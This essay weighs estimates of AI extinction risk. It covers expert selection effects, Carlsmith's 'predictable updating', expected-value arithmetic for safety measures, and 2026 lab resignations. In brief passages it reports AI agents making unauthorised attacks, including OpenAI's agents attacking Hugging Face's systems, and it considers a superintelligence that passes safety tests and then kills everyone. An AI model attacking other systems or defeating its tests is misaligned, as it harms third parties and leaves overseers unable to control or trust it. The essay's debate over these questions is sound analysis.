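*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community. The ethnographers studied forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They saw a danger that everyone might come to think alike. That danger doesn't show that the members are wrong, and the 2024 interviews with safety experts found plenty of disagreement.

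*No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, an essay on the same kind of forum, answers the charge that worry about AI is an enthusiasm of computer scientists. It argues that the first people to notice a danger from a new technology will nearly always be those who work on it or close to it, since nobody else could know about it or judge the arguments. The essay compares them to the physicists who were probably the first to worry about nuclear weapons, and says it would have been a mistake to ignore that worry on the grounds that they were all physicists.

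That is a good answer to anyone who treats selection as a refutation, but it doesn't restore the consensus's full value as evidence, because the physicists could test their ideas in a laboratory. The best way to find out how much selection matters is to look at people who didn't choose to hear the case. Field's readers, who got their passages at random, barely changed their views. Superforecasters who had joined a tournament about many kinds of risk also changed theirs very little, even after months of structured debate. The newcomers at Harvard who did change their views had chosen to attend the event. These results are what one would expect if a good part of the agreement among worried experts comes from who stays in the discussion, but the evidence is thin.

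Sceptics pass through filters too. A researcher who reads one sensational article about killer robots, finds it absurd and never looks at the subject again will spend the rest of her career among colleagues who did the same. She too will find that nearly everyone she respects agrees with her.

### Money and careers

Many people suspect that money and career concerns lead AI developers to give lower estimates of extinction risk. An engineer with a large salary and shares in the company would have a lot to lose if she came to believe its product might kill everyone. She could resign, stay and feel terrible, or find reasons to think the risk is small.

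This is plausible, but evidence for it is hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. But optimism about what AI will be able to do is different from optimism about safety. A researcher who expects superintelligence within ten years accepts one of the main premises in the argument for doom, and could therefore give a higher estimate of extinction risk than a colleague who expects AI to stall.

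In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed a little more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (averages of 3.57 and 3.27), as the suspicion predicts. But only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be chance. Industry respondents also disagreed more strongly than academics with the statement that safety work wastes time.

Interviews with 25 researchers suggest that money does not simply make people play down the danger, at least on one premise. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about a scenario in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, faster each time and eventually without human help. Twenty researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than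 researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. If money simply made people play down the danger, one might expect the company researchers to be more sceptical.

People who work at AI companies may believe in explosive growth because they have seen more capable systems than outsiders have, but they may also have a financial reason. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations. Investors will pay more for a company if they think its AI will transform the economy and stay under control. Believing that AI will be that powerful tends to raise a person's P(doom), while believing that it will be controllable lowers it. A financial interest could therefore encourage someone to hold both beliefs and leave their estimate almost anywhere.

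The interviews can't settle this either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. A better test would track whether the same researchers' estimates change as they join companies, leave them or sell their shares. It should also include people who work for organisations that exist to prevent extinction, since they would have to find another job if they decided the risk was negligible.

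### Why machine-learning researchers stay calm

Many researchers give estimates that aren't low and still seem untroubled, which Bensinger tried to explain in 2023. About half of the researchers in a 2022 survey had said there was at least a 10% chance that AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Bensinger thought no one would have guessed this from their public conversation.

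He explains this by saying that most of them have no firm theory of why things will go well. They assume that things will go well by default, and that nobody needs to do anything differently until the evidence to the contrary is overwhelming. He thinks several habits keep this assumption in place, including confusion about what it means to be conservative. He borrows an example about a toll bridge from an early text by Yudkowsky. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many as expected will cross, most of them in heavy trucks. Researchers who predict modest effects from AI sound sober, but they are being cautious like the accountant when safety calls for the engineer's kind of caution.

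Another habit is waiting for an alarm. Yudkowsky argued that no event before AGI will make everybody realize at once that it is time to act, because every early sign will be open to dispute. Nobody wants to be the first in the room to look frightened, so everyone keeps a calm face, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

Bensinger adds that researchers treat AGI as one more machine-learning system. They plan as though it will resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in everything that matters for safety, though hardly any of them would claim this explicitly. Extinction is also so large and abstract that people think about it as they would about a myth. Someone who would be horrified by a plan to kill every person in Britain can discuss the death of all humanity cheerfully.

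One reader replied that Bensinger had misread the researchers by treating them as people who believe there is a serious chance of extinction and then behave oddly. The reader thought most of them probably have no such belief. In the reader's view, they distrust abstract arguments that reach dramatic conclusions without direct evidence, so they hardly consider the possibility that AI kills everyone. They give a percentage when surveyed, but it doesn't reflect a stable belief. The reader also pointed out that only about 17% of those invited had answered the survey, and that people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer.

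A different kind of survey supports the reply. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threat is not the biggest worry for most of them. An open question shows whether people already had extinction in mind, because it doesn't suggest the idea as a question about its probability does. But the centre asked only for the biggest worry, so a researcher who put extinction at 5% could still name disinformation because she sees it every day.

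If the reply is right, the dispute is about standards of evidence, and it is reasonable to distrust abstract arguments. AI researchers have seen their field promise a great deal and fail to deliver, and long chains of plausible reasoning have often led people astray. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an "engineering" approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a "philosophy" approach, which focuses on the limit of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that no present system could carry out. Someone who takes the engineering approach and ignores thought experiments will avoid many false alarms.

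One weakness of this standard is that it works best when the first failures are small enough to learn from, and people disagree about whether AI's first serious failure would be small. Another is that it also counts against reassuring predictions. The claim that engineers will make AI safe because they have always managed to make new technologies safe is an inference from bridges and aeroplanes to something nobody has built yet, so a person who rejects theoretical arguments for doom ought to be just as wary of it. Applied evenly, the standard would leave many researchers unsure about extinction rather than thinking it very unlikely.

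Someone with this standard should also be able to name the evidence that would change her mind and say how likely it is to appear. Those answers limit how low her estimate can be today.

### Changing one's mind in advance

Carlsmith works out these limits in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay he wrote after the release of GPT-4. He had noticed people becoming much more worried each time a better AI system came out, even when they had expected the improvement. He thought this was a mistake, and that he had made it too.

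The mistake breaks the rule, which Nora's and Victor's estimates obeyed, that today's credence should equal the average of one's expected future credences:

P(doom) = P(E₁) × P(doom | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(doom | E₂) + …,

where E₁, E₂ and so on are the different things that the person might learn, exactly one of which will turn out to be the case. Suppose Ines expects the next few years of research to leave her at either 20% or 2%, and thinks the two equally likely. Her estimate now should be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. If she says 2% because nothing alarming has happened yet, she is leaving out half of the futures she expects.

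The rule allows people to predict which way their opinion will probably move, though it is sometimes taken to forbid this. Carlsmith gives an example. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Their P(doom) will be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They have an 80% chance of becoming more worried, which is consistent with the rule because the likely rise of 8 points balances the unlikely fall of 32.

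The rule limits how far someone can expect their credence to move. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If a person at 1% sees a 30% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone contributes 0.3 × 10% = 3% to the average of their possible future credences, so their credence today should already be at least 3%.

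This matters most for people with very low estimates. Thorstad once gave a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, though Carlsmith reports that Thorstad later thought even this too high and doubted whether such estimates make methodological sense. Someone who really holds that credence must think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

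It also applies to anyone who is waiting for respectable opinion to change. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who will stay below one in a thousand until the case for doom has the usual academic credentials, such as a paper in *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would take her above 1%, then her estimate should already be above one in a thousand. Some of these signals have become stronger since he wrote this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes up a scenario that many researchers used to leave to futurists. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and people from Anthropic and Microsoft. Writing about the scenario doesn't commit any of them to a high P(doom). But a sceptic who told herself in 2023 that she would worry when people like these did should ask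 how likely she thought that was at the time.

A person can grow steadily more worried without making an error. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace, in which a passenger on a riverboat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is 8% when she sets out. If she passes the one-mile point and sees no sign, it rises to 10%, as she expected it probably would. A person who thinks AGI is likely to arrive and unlikely to kill anyone is in the same position. Each year of rapid progress makes AGI's arrival seem more likely, so worry should rise a little before it falls. But the missing sign wouldn't justify the passenger suddenly feeling that her chance of dying is 50%.

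Carlsmith attributes jumps like that to the gut, by which he means the part of a person that reacts only to what feels real. He laughed when he first heard about AI risk in 2013. Later he read the arguments and took them seriously, but he couldn't picture what they described. He associated nuclear war with burning cities, and pandemics with sores and hazmat suits. For AI he had "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. Years afterwards he tried the new language models and was startled by them, even though they were about as good as he had predicted.

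Gut feelings are slow to adjust because they respond to particular things seen close up, and future events can't yet be seen that way. Young men who sign up for a war may say that they expect the trenches to be awful, and mean it, and still be unprepared for them. Everybody knows that they will die, but a doctor's diagnosis can make it feel like news. When someone is asked for their P(doom) on an ordinary afternoon, their gut feeling that nothing is wrong lowers their answer. In the GPT-6 example, a person might guess that a scary-smart system would put their estimate at 20%, when it would actually put it at 50%. Their estimate today would then be 18% when it should be 42%.

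He found the same error in his own report. He had put the chance of advanced, goal-directed systems at 65% and the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which implied a risk of about 8% if the systems arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. This was one reason he decided that 5% was too low.

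This method of correction depends on trusting one's future fear, and fear can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now because of that. Carlsmith accepts this and says that when to trust one's future reactions is a matter of judgement. He generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. People can also react too little when they encounter advanced AI, since they get used to new machines quickly and find it hard to feel that the world is changing when their everyday lives look the same. He thinks that anyone who becomes less afraid on encountering advanced AI should take that change seriously too.

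Bringing gut feelings into line with abstract beliefs can harm the person who does it. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to Carlsmith's essay, describes what happened when the writer came to believe on a gut level what they had long believed in the abstract about death and AI. Carlsmith also says that making horrible things vivid isn't always productive, and that staying motivated and avoiding depression is a separate skill.

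People also don't keep a complete list of possible futures with a probability for each, so their estimates wobble in ways that the rule doesn't allow. A reader of the essay worked out that a consistent person at 20% should see less than a half-percent chance of going up to 30% and back down ten times in a row. Christiano, Carlsmith and Alexander have all reported such swings. Grace suggested that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about. If that is right, someone who wants to know their own P(doom) should estimate it on several different days and roughly average the answers.

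People also shouldn't defend an old number for the sake of consistency. If a sceptic once put the risk at one in five million and now feels that 20% is about right, the old number may simply have been wrong. In that case, Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" and go to 20%, rather than stop at 1% because the evidence since then hasn't been surprising enough to justify the whole move. He would give the same advice to someone near certainty who starts to see signs of hope.

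## Whether partial concern amounts to dismissal

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Explaining his decision on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade and wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

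Fortune (2026) counts this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. This time, unlike before, a senior employee publicly backed the warning while staying in his job.

Both men were talking about future systems. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI improves itself. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now. But he also said colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

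### Alarm, marketing or complacency

Many people outside the industry took Hubinger's 10% figure as a safety warning, though inside an AI lab such a number can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Hardly anyone would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug, and people can avoid a plane more easily than they can avoid the effects of AI.

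Others saw the warnings as a sales pitch. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls them "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, the warnings imply that a machine able to destroy humanity must be powerful enough to deserve enormous investment. Serazio (2026) agrees in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The timing encouraged suspicion, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said she was shocked by the warnings but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

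Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had little to gain from a higher valuation. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the interviews about automating AI research, told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false", though he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products (openparliament.ca).

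This evidence counters a charge of insincerity, but Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He objects to how the warnings benefit the industry, and a sincere warning can still raise a share price. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (Yu, 2026) summarises a discussion in which Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, made much the same point. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought that recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which suggested to him that the developers don't fully understand their own models. None of this helps much in judging whether 10% is right, since companies can profit from warning about a real danger.

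Someone could also think Hubinger's figure understates the danger. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI, thinks the chance that it kills everyone is about 80%, according to Alexander. A person who shares that estimate may hear "more than 10%" as a way to admit the danger without having to do much about it.

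### The charge, premise by premise

The suspicion of complacency can extend to everyone who takes the risk to be real but well short of certain. As an argument, it runs as follows:

- Someone well below certainty expects humanity to survive.
- Someone who expects humanity to survive will not back adequate measures.
- Partial concern is therefore dismissal in effect.

The claim about expectation is false for part of the range, since a person at 60% is well short of certain and expects doom. It also relies on two meanings of "expects", thinking that something will probably happen and planning for it. A person at 10% thinks that humanity will probably survive, but she may still plan for extinction, just as a family may buy fire insurance without thinking its house will burn down. Similarly, passengers would want to get out of a car driven by a ten-year-old who had never driven before, even if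 they expected to survive the ride. The reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* who arrived at 2.6% compared humanity's position to sitting in such a car, and guessed that the ride would carry a 3% risk of death.

The claim about measures is partly about how people behave, and the evidence is against it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). In Politico's poll a few days earlier, only 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Most people who favour slowing down must therefore be well short of certain, although some may be thinking about jobs or hacking rather than extinction. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development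 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

People who are sceptical of extinction risk can still want strong measures on AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wants companies to stop extending the powers of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He supports a boycott and suggests that Congress should act next. Conversely, most voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't count it among their two most important issues, so a high estimate of the risk doesn't guarantee action.

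Some people may accept the second premise because of an unstated standard for government action. The head of an American group that campaigns for a pause in AI development suspects that part of the AI safety community leans towards near-certainty about doom for political reasons. On a strongly libertarian view, the state may stop developers only if the harm is practically guaranteed, so anyone who holds that view and wants a ban needs a very high P(doom). She doesn't share the view, and points out that most of us want kitchens inspected even though any one sandwich from a dirty kitchen probably won't poison anybody. Another member of the community replied that this didn't match their experience, and that they often heard people say a risk of 1, 5 or 10% was enough to take very seriously. If she is right about some people, their burden of proof for government action is too high, and it would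 make more sense to lower it than to raise everyone's estimate to 95%.

Much also depends on what counts as "adequate". If only a worldwide halt can save humanity, people who support nothing beyond testing requirements are backing an inadequate measure, but they may believe that testing will work. If so, they may be making a fatal mistake, but they haven't ignored the risk, just as a patient who takes a weak medicine because she thinks her illness is mild hasn't ignored the illness.

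Before anyone knows the outcome, the fair way to judge whether partial concern amounts to dismissal is to compare what people believe about the risk with what they are willing to give up to reduce it. Judging by the outcome could make partial concern look like dismissal "in effect", because if everyone dies, it will make no difference whether people had supported weak measures or none. But that standard would also count campaigners who tried and failed to get a ban as dismissers.

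### What a given risk justifies

Let p be the probability of extinction without some measure, r the fraction of that risk the measure would remove, L the number of lives at stake, and C the cost of the measure expressed in lives. The measure is worth adopting if

p × r × L > C.

If L is the eight billion people alive now and r is 10%, then at p = 1% the measure saves 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation. At p = 50%, it saves 400 million. A cheap measure is justified at either probability, but one that costs the equivalent of 50 million lives is justified only at 50%.

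| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Worth a cost of 1 million lives? | 50 million? | 500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3 million | Yes | No | No |
| 1% | 8 million | Yes | No | No |
| 10% | 80 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50% | 400 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 95% | 760 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row is the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100. Even at that probability, the measure would save an expected 3 million lives, which would justify spending $3 trillion if a government valued a life at only $1 million, much less than American regulators do. The measure with a toll of 50 million lives becomes worthwhile at a probability of only 6.25%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% would give the same answers throughout the table, and would disagree only about measures with a toll of between 80 and 400 million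 lives.

The formula also shows why worrying more doesn't always mean supporting more measures. Suppose a government is considering mandatory safety tests. Someone who puts the risk at 95%, but thinks superintelligence would pass the tests and then kill everyone, might estimate that the tests remove a thousandth of the risk, which comes to 7.6 million expected lives saved. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks the tests remove a tenth of it gets 40 million, and so has about five times as much reason to support them.

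These calculations are at least as unreliable as the estimates of P(doom) they use, and r is no easier to estimate. They are most useful for finding out whether people who disagree about a policy differ over the size of the risk, how well the measure would work, or its cost.

### From many small measures to a halt

MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. Many measures, including technical research, regulation and ways of slowing an intelligence explosion, would each help a bit, and many are easy wins. He wants people to pursue most of them at once, while avoiding any that would worsen other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

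The top of his range is forty times the bottom, but a cheap measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile at both ends. Small measures can also add up. If the risk is 10% and ten measures each remove a tenth of whatever remains, the risk falls to about 3.5%, which saves about 520 million lives in expectation. The first measure saves 80 million and the tenth only 31 million, so at some point further measures stop being worth their cost. This assumes that the measures work independently. If a superintelligence could defeat all ten for the same reason, they would amount to a single defence. Someone who really puts the risk at 40% also has reason to go beyond cheap measures.

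The head of the pause campaign thinks that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough to justify trying to pause AI, and that differences above that level rarely affect what people should do. A rough calculation supports the first claim. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, so a pause that removed a quarter of the risk would save 100 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year. If AI's medical discoveries would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, and a pause of up to 16 years would save lives on balance. At 1%, the limit would be about three years.

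On the same assumptions, the limit at 50% would be more than 160 years, so differences between estimates above 5% matter for how long a pause should last. In reality, a short pause would probably remove less of the risk than a long one. The calculation also doesn't help someone like Jonas, who expects a halt to raise the risk. For him r is negative, so the more likely he thinks extinction is, the more firmly he should oppose a halt.

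Yudkowsky and Soares think lesser measures would accomplish almost nothing, and they want an international ban. Some readers of their book wished they had asked for something more modest. One of its defenders replied that an easier measure is worth choosing only if it protects people, and that those who believe in smaller steps should say so and pursue them, but also say they would support a ban. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about r, asking for weak rules because they are popular would waste whatever time is left. But even someone at 95% should allow for being wrong about which measures work, and a light testing regime is worth having in case it helps. The reviewer at 2.6% objected that near-certainty makes everything except a ban look futile, including alignment research that could matter a great deal.

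Sceptics think that even moderate figures are alarmist. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who develop AI, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics have no standard argument for them to answer. Seymour argues more specifically that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He says it is a fixed function that does nothing between uses. In his view, researchers describe its behaviour in terms of goals because this helps them predict it, and then treat the goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as staying switched on.

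That is a good reason to be careful with the word "goal", but it doesn't remove the danger. In Newport's description of an agent, an ordinary program sends a language model a goal and a description of the current situation, carries out the model's suggestion, records the result and repeats the process. The loop supplies the persistence that the model lacks. A chess program has no desires, but it will still take your queen if that helps it win. To reach a very low estimate, Seymour would also need to show that such loops can't become capable enough to threaten humanity's existence. Newport doubts that they can, though he thinks they could still do a great deal of harm. Many AI researchers, however, take the threat to humanity's existence seriously.

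If the sceptics are right, taking extinction risk too seriously can also do harm by drawing attention away from lost jobs and data centres' energy use. Someone who has thought about the arguments and puts the risk at 0.001% would value a measure that removes a tenth of that risk as highly as one that saves 8,000 lives. She should oppose most of what the campaigners want, while still giving the risk the weight she thinks it deserves.

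### Inferring safety from uncertainty

Other people give the risk little weight because they think nobody can know how large it is. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that no one can predict where AI will lead and that people should press ahead with it. Alexander replied that this was the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

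A more careful version of Cowen's argument holds that extinction deserves only a small share of the probability because it is only one of a vast number of ways the future could go. But that share depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "humanity survives" and "humanity doesn't" seems to give extinction 50%. Dividing them into a thousand detailed stories gives each story 0.1%, but three of them might end in extinction, or six hundred. Ignorance alone therefore can't support either a low estimate or a high one.

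Uncertainty about a low estimate can even be a reason to raise it. Suppose a person at 1% starts to doubt her own judgement. She now thinks there is a 90% chance that 1% is the right figure, an 8% chance that the right figure is zero, and a 2% chance that it is 30%. Her new estimate should be

0.9 × 1% + 0.08 × 0% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.5%.

She thinks her old figure is four times as likely to have been too high as too low, but her estimate still rises by half because it had much more room to go up than down. Someone at 95% who came to doubt her judgement would usually lower her estimate for the same reason.

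One forum user agrees with Cowen that the future is hard to predict, and thinks it is getting harder, but draws the opposite conclusion. The user thinks someone who puts the chance of doom at 1% should still be highly concerned and want action to keep people safe. The user had spent years hearing climate sceptics treat doubt about the forecasts as grounds for doing nothing.

A related habit is to say "I'm not convinced" and then behave as if the risk were zero. Someone could just as easily assume that AI is dangerous until its makers prove it safe. Which default is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is the comparison used in the decision rule.

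### Very small probabilities and vast stakes

The rule has its own weakness. In an online argument about superintelligence, one sceptic suggested that alien warships might be on their way to demolish the Earth, and that advanced AI might be our only hope of survival. Nobody could prove this false, and the sceptic asked whether the people who worried about AI were willing to take that chance.

The joke works because multiplying by a large enough L can make any story seem urgent. If someone counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing them all amounts to a million lives in expectation, and whoever tells the story can always add more people. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. Ignoring low enough probabilities may be reasonable,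 though philosophers don't agree on where the line is or why there should be one. The warships also show that at such tiny probabilities there is usually some equally far-fetched story in which the same precaution causes the disaster.

Most of the disagreement about AI concerns much larger probabilities. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260, and the table counted only people alive now. Thorstad's former figure of one in five million is closer to the problem cases. At that level, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 160 lives in expectation, and a government would probably be sensible to spend its money on road safety instead. Anyone who ignores the risk on these grounds needs a better reason to believe it is that small than the strangeness of the idea.

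### When a low figure does become dismissal

One way to recognise dismissal is to ask whether a person would act any differently if their estimate of the risk were zero. If they wouldn't, even on measures that would burden them very little, the estimate isn't affecting their decisions. Englander's dismissers say openly that the risk should play no part in policy, while others state an estimate and then ignore it when deciding what to support.

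Maria, the dentist who puts the risk at 10%, is a hard case because she thinks nothing she does will shift the odds. Suppose that writing to her representative would take half an hour and remove a trillionth of the risk. The letter would then save 0.1 × 8 billion ÷ 1 trillion = 0.0008 lives in expectation. If each person saved would live another 40 years, that is equivalent to giving one stranger about 12 more days of life. Most people would give up half an hour for that.

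The danger is not improbable by Maria's own estimate. Only her share in preventing it is tiny, as a single voter's share in an election result is. That answers an objection she might raise, that this is another calculation that multiplies a tiny number by an enormous one. A trillionth is also a modest guess, since it implies that a billion letters would remove only a thousandth of the risk. She might have a better use for the half hour, such as treating a patient who can't pay, and if she has compared the two and chosen the patient, she hasn't dismissed the risk. But if she has never made the comparison, she is closer to dismissing the risk, even at 10%, than a sceptic who has made it and puts the risk at 0.1%.

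People also use low figures to end a discussion. An official who responds to a proposed safety measure with "it's only 2%" hasn't addressed its cost or effectiveness. She might be right to reject it, but a 2% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 160 million, so the figure alone doesn't justify her decision. Another warning sign is when someone keeps changing what evidence they require, such as by promising to worry after the first serious incident and then explaining after each one why it doesn't count.

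People can also dismiss the risk while assigning it a high probability. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely, believes nothing can be done about it and refuses to support even a cheap measure is leaving the risk out of their decisions as completely as someone who puts the probability at zero.

### People who state a high figure and keep building

Newport accuses Anthropic's researchers of saying that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, probably can't keep it from going off by accident, and have no interest in stopping. This raises the question of why researchers who believe the risk is above 10% keep going to work.

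Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in his own thread that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The second reason is the usual defence, which holds that if superintelligence is coming anyway, it is better for people who understand the danger to build it first. Some also argue that making future systems safe will require help from more powerful AI, which somebody has to build. Nolan attributes this view to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also favours a slower pace and binding rules for every company. Krueger thinks the chief executives are desperate for someone to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe it is possible. Some people join a company to reduce the risk. According to Chivers, Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team in the same statement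 in which he warned that most people could die.

The defence is consistent. Suppose the race would carry a 20% risk of extinction without a particular company and 18% with that company in the lead, so that taking part saves 160 million lives in expectation. Someone who believes this can put the risk at 18% and keep working there without dismissing it. But if the company's presence makes its rivals hurry and raises the risk to 21%, taking part causes 80 million more deaths in expectation. The defence depends on a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can measure, and the people estimating it own shares in the company.

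This argument has a discouraging record. Seymour notes that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Both times, people worried about a race added another competitor to it. At most one company can be right that it is the most responsible, even if several believe it.

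How AI companies act when they can slow down is better evidence of how much weight they give the risk. The record is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised attacks. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it describes as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release. A company that would stop if its rivals did could support a binding agreement, say publicly what would make it stop, and let outsiders check whether it had stopped.

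Coxon's main complaint is about who gets to decide. He accepts that people at Anthropic understand the stakes, but calls entering the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". The decision rule doesn't address this complaint, because it adds up lives without accounting for who agreed to risk them. A surgeon may be right that an operation is worth a 10% chance of death and still need the patient's consent. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans said it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.
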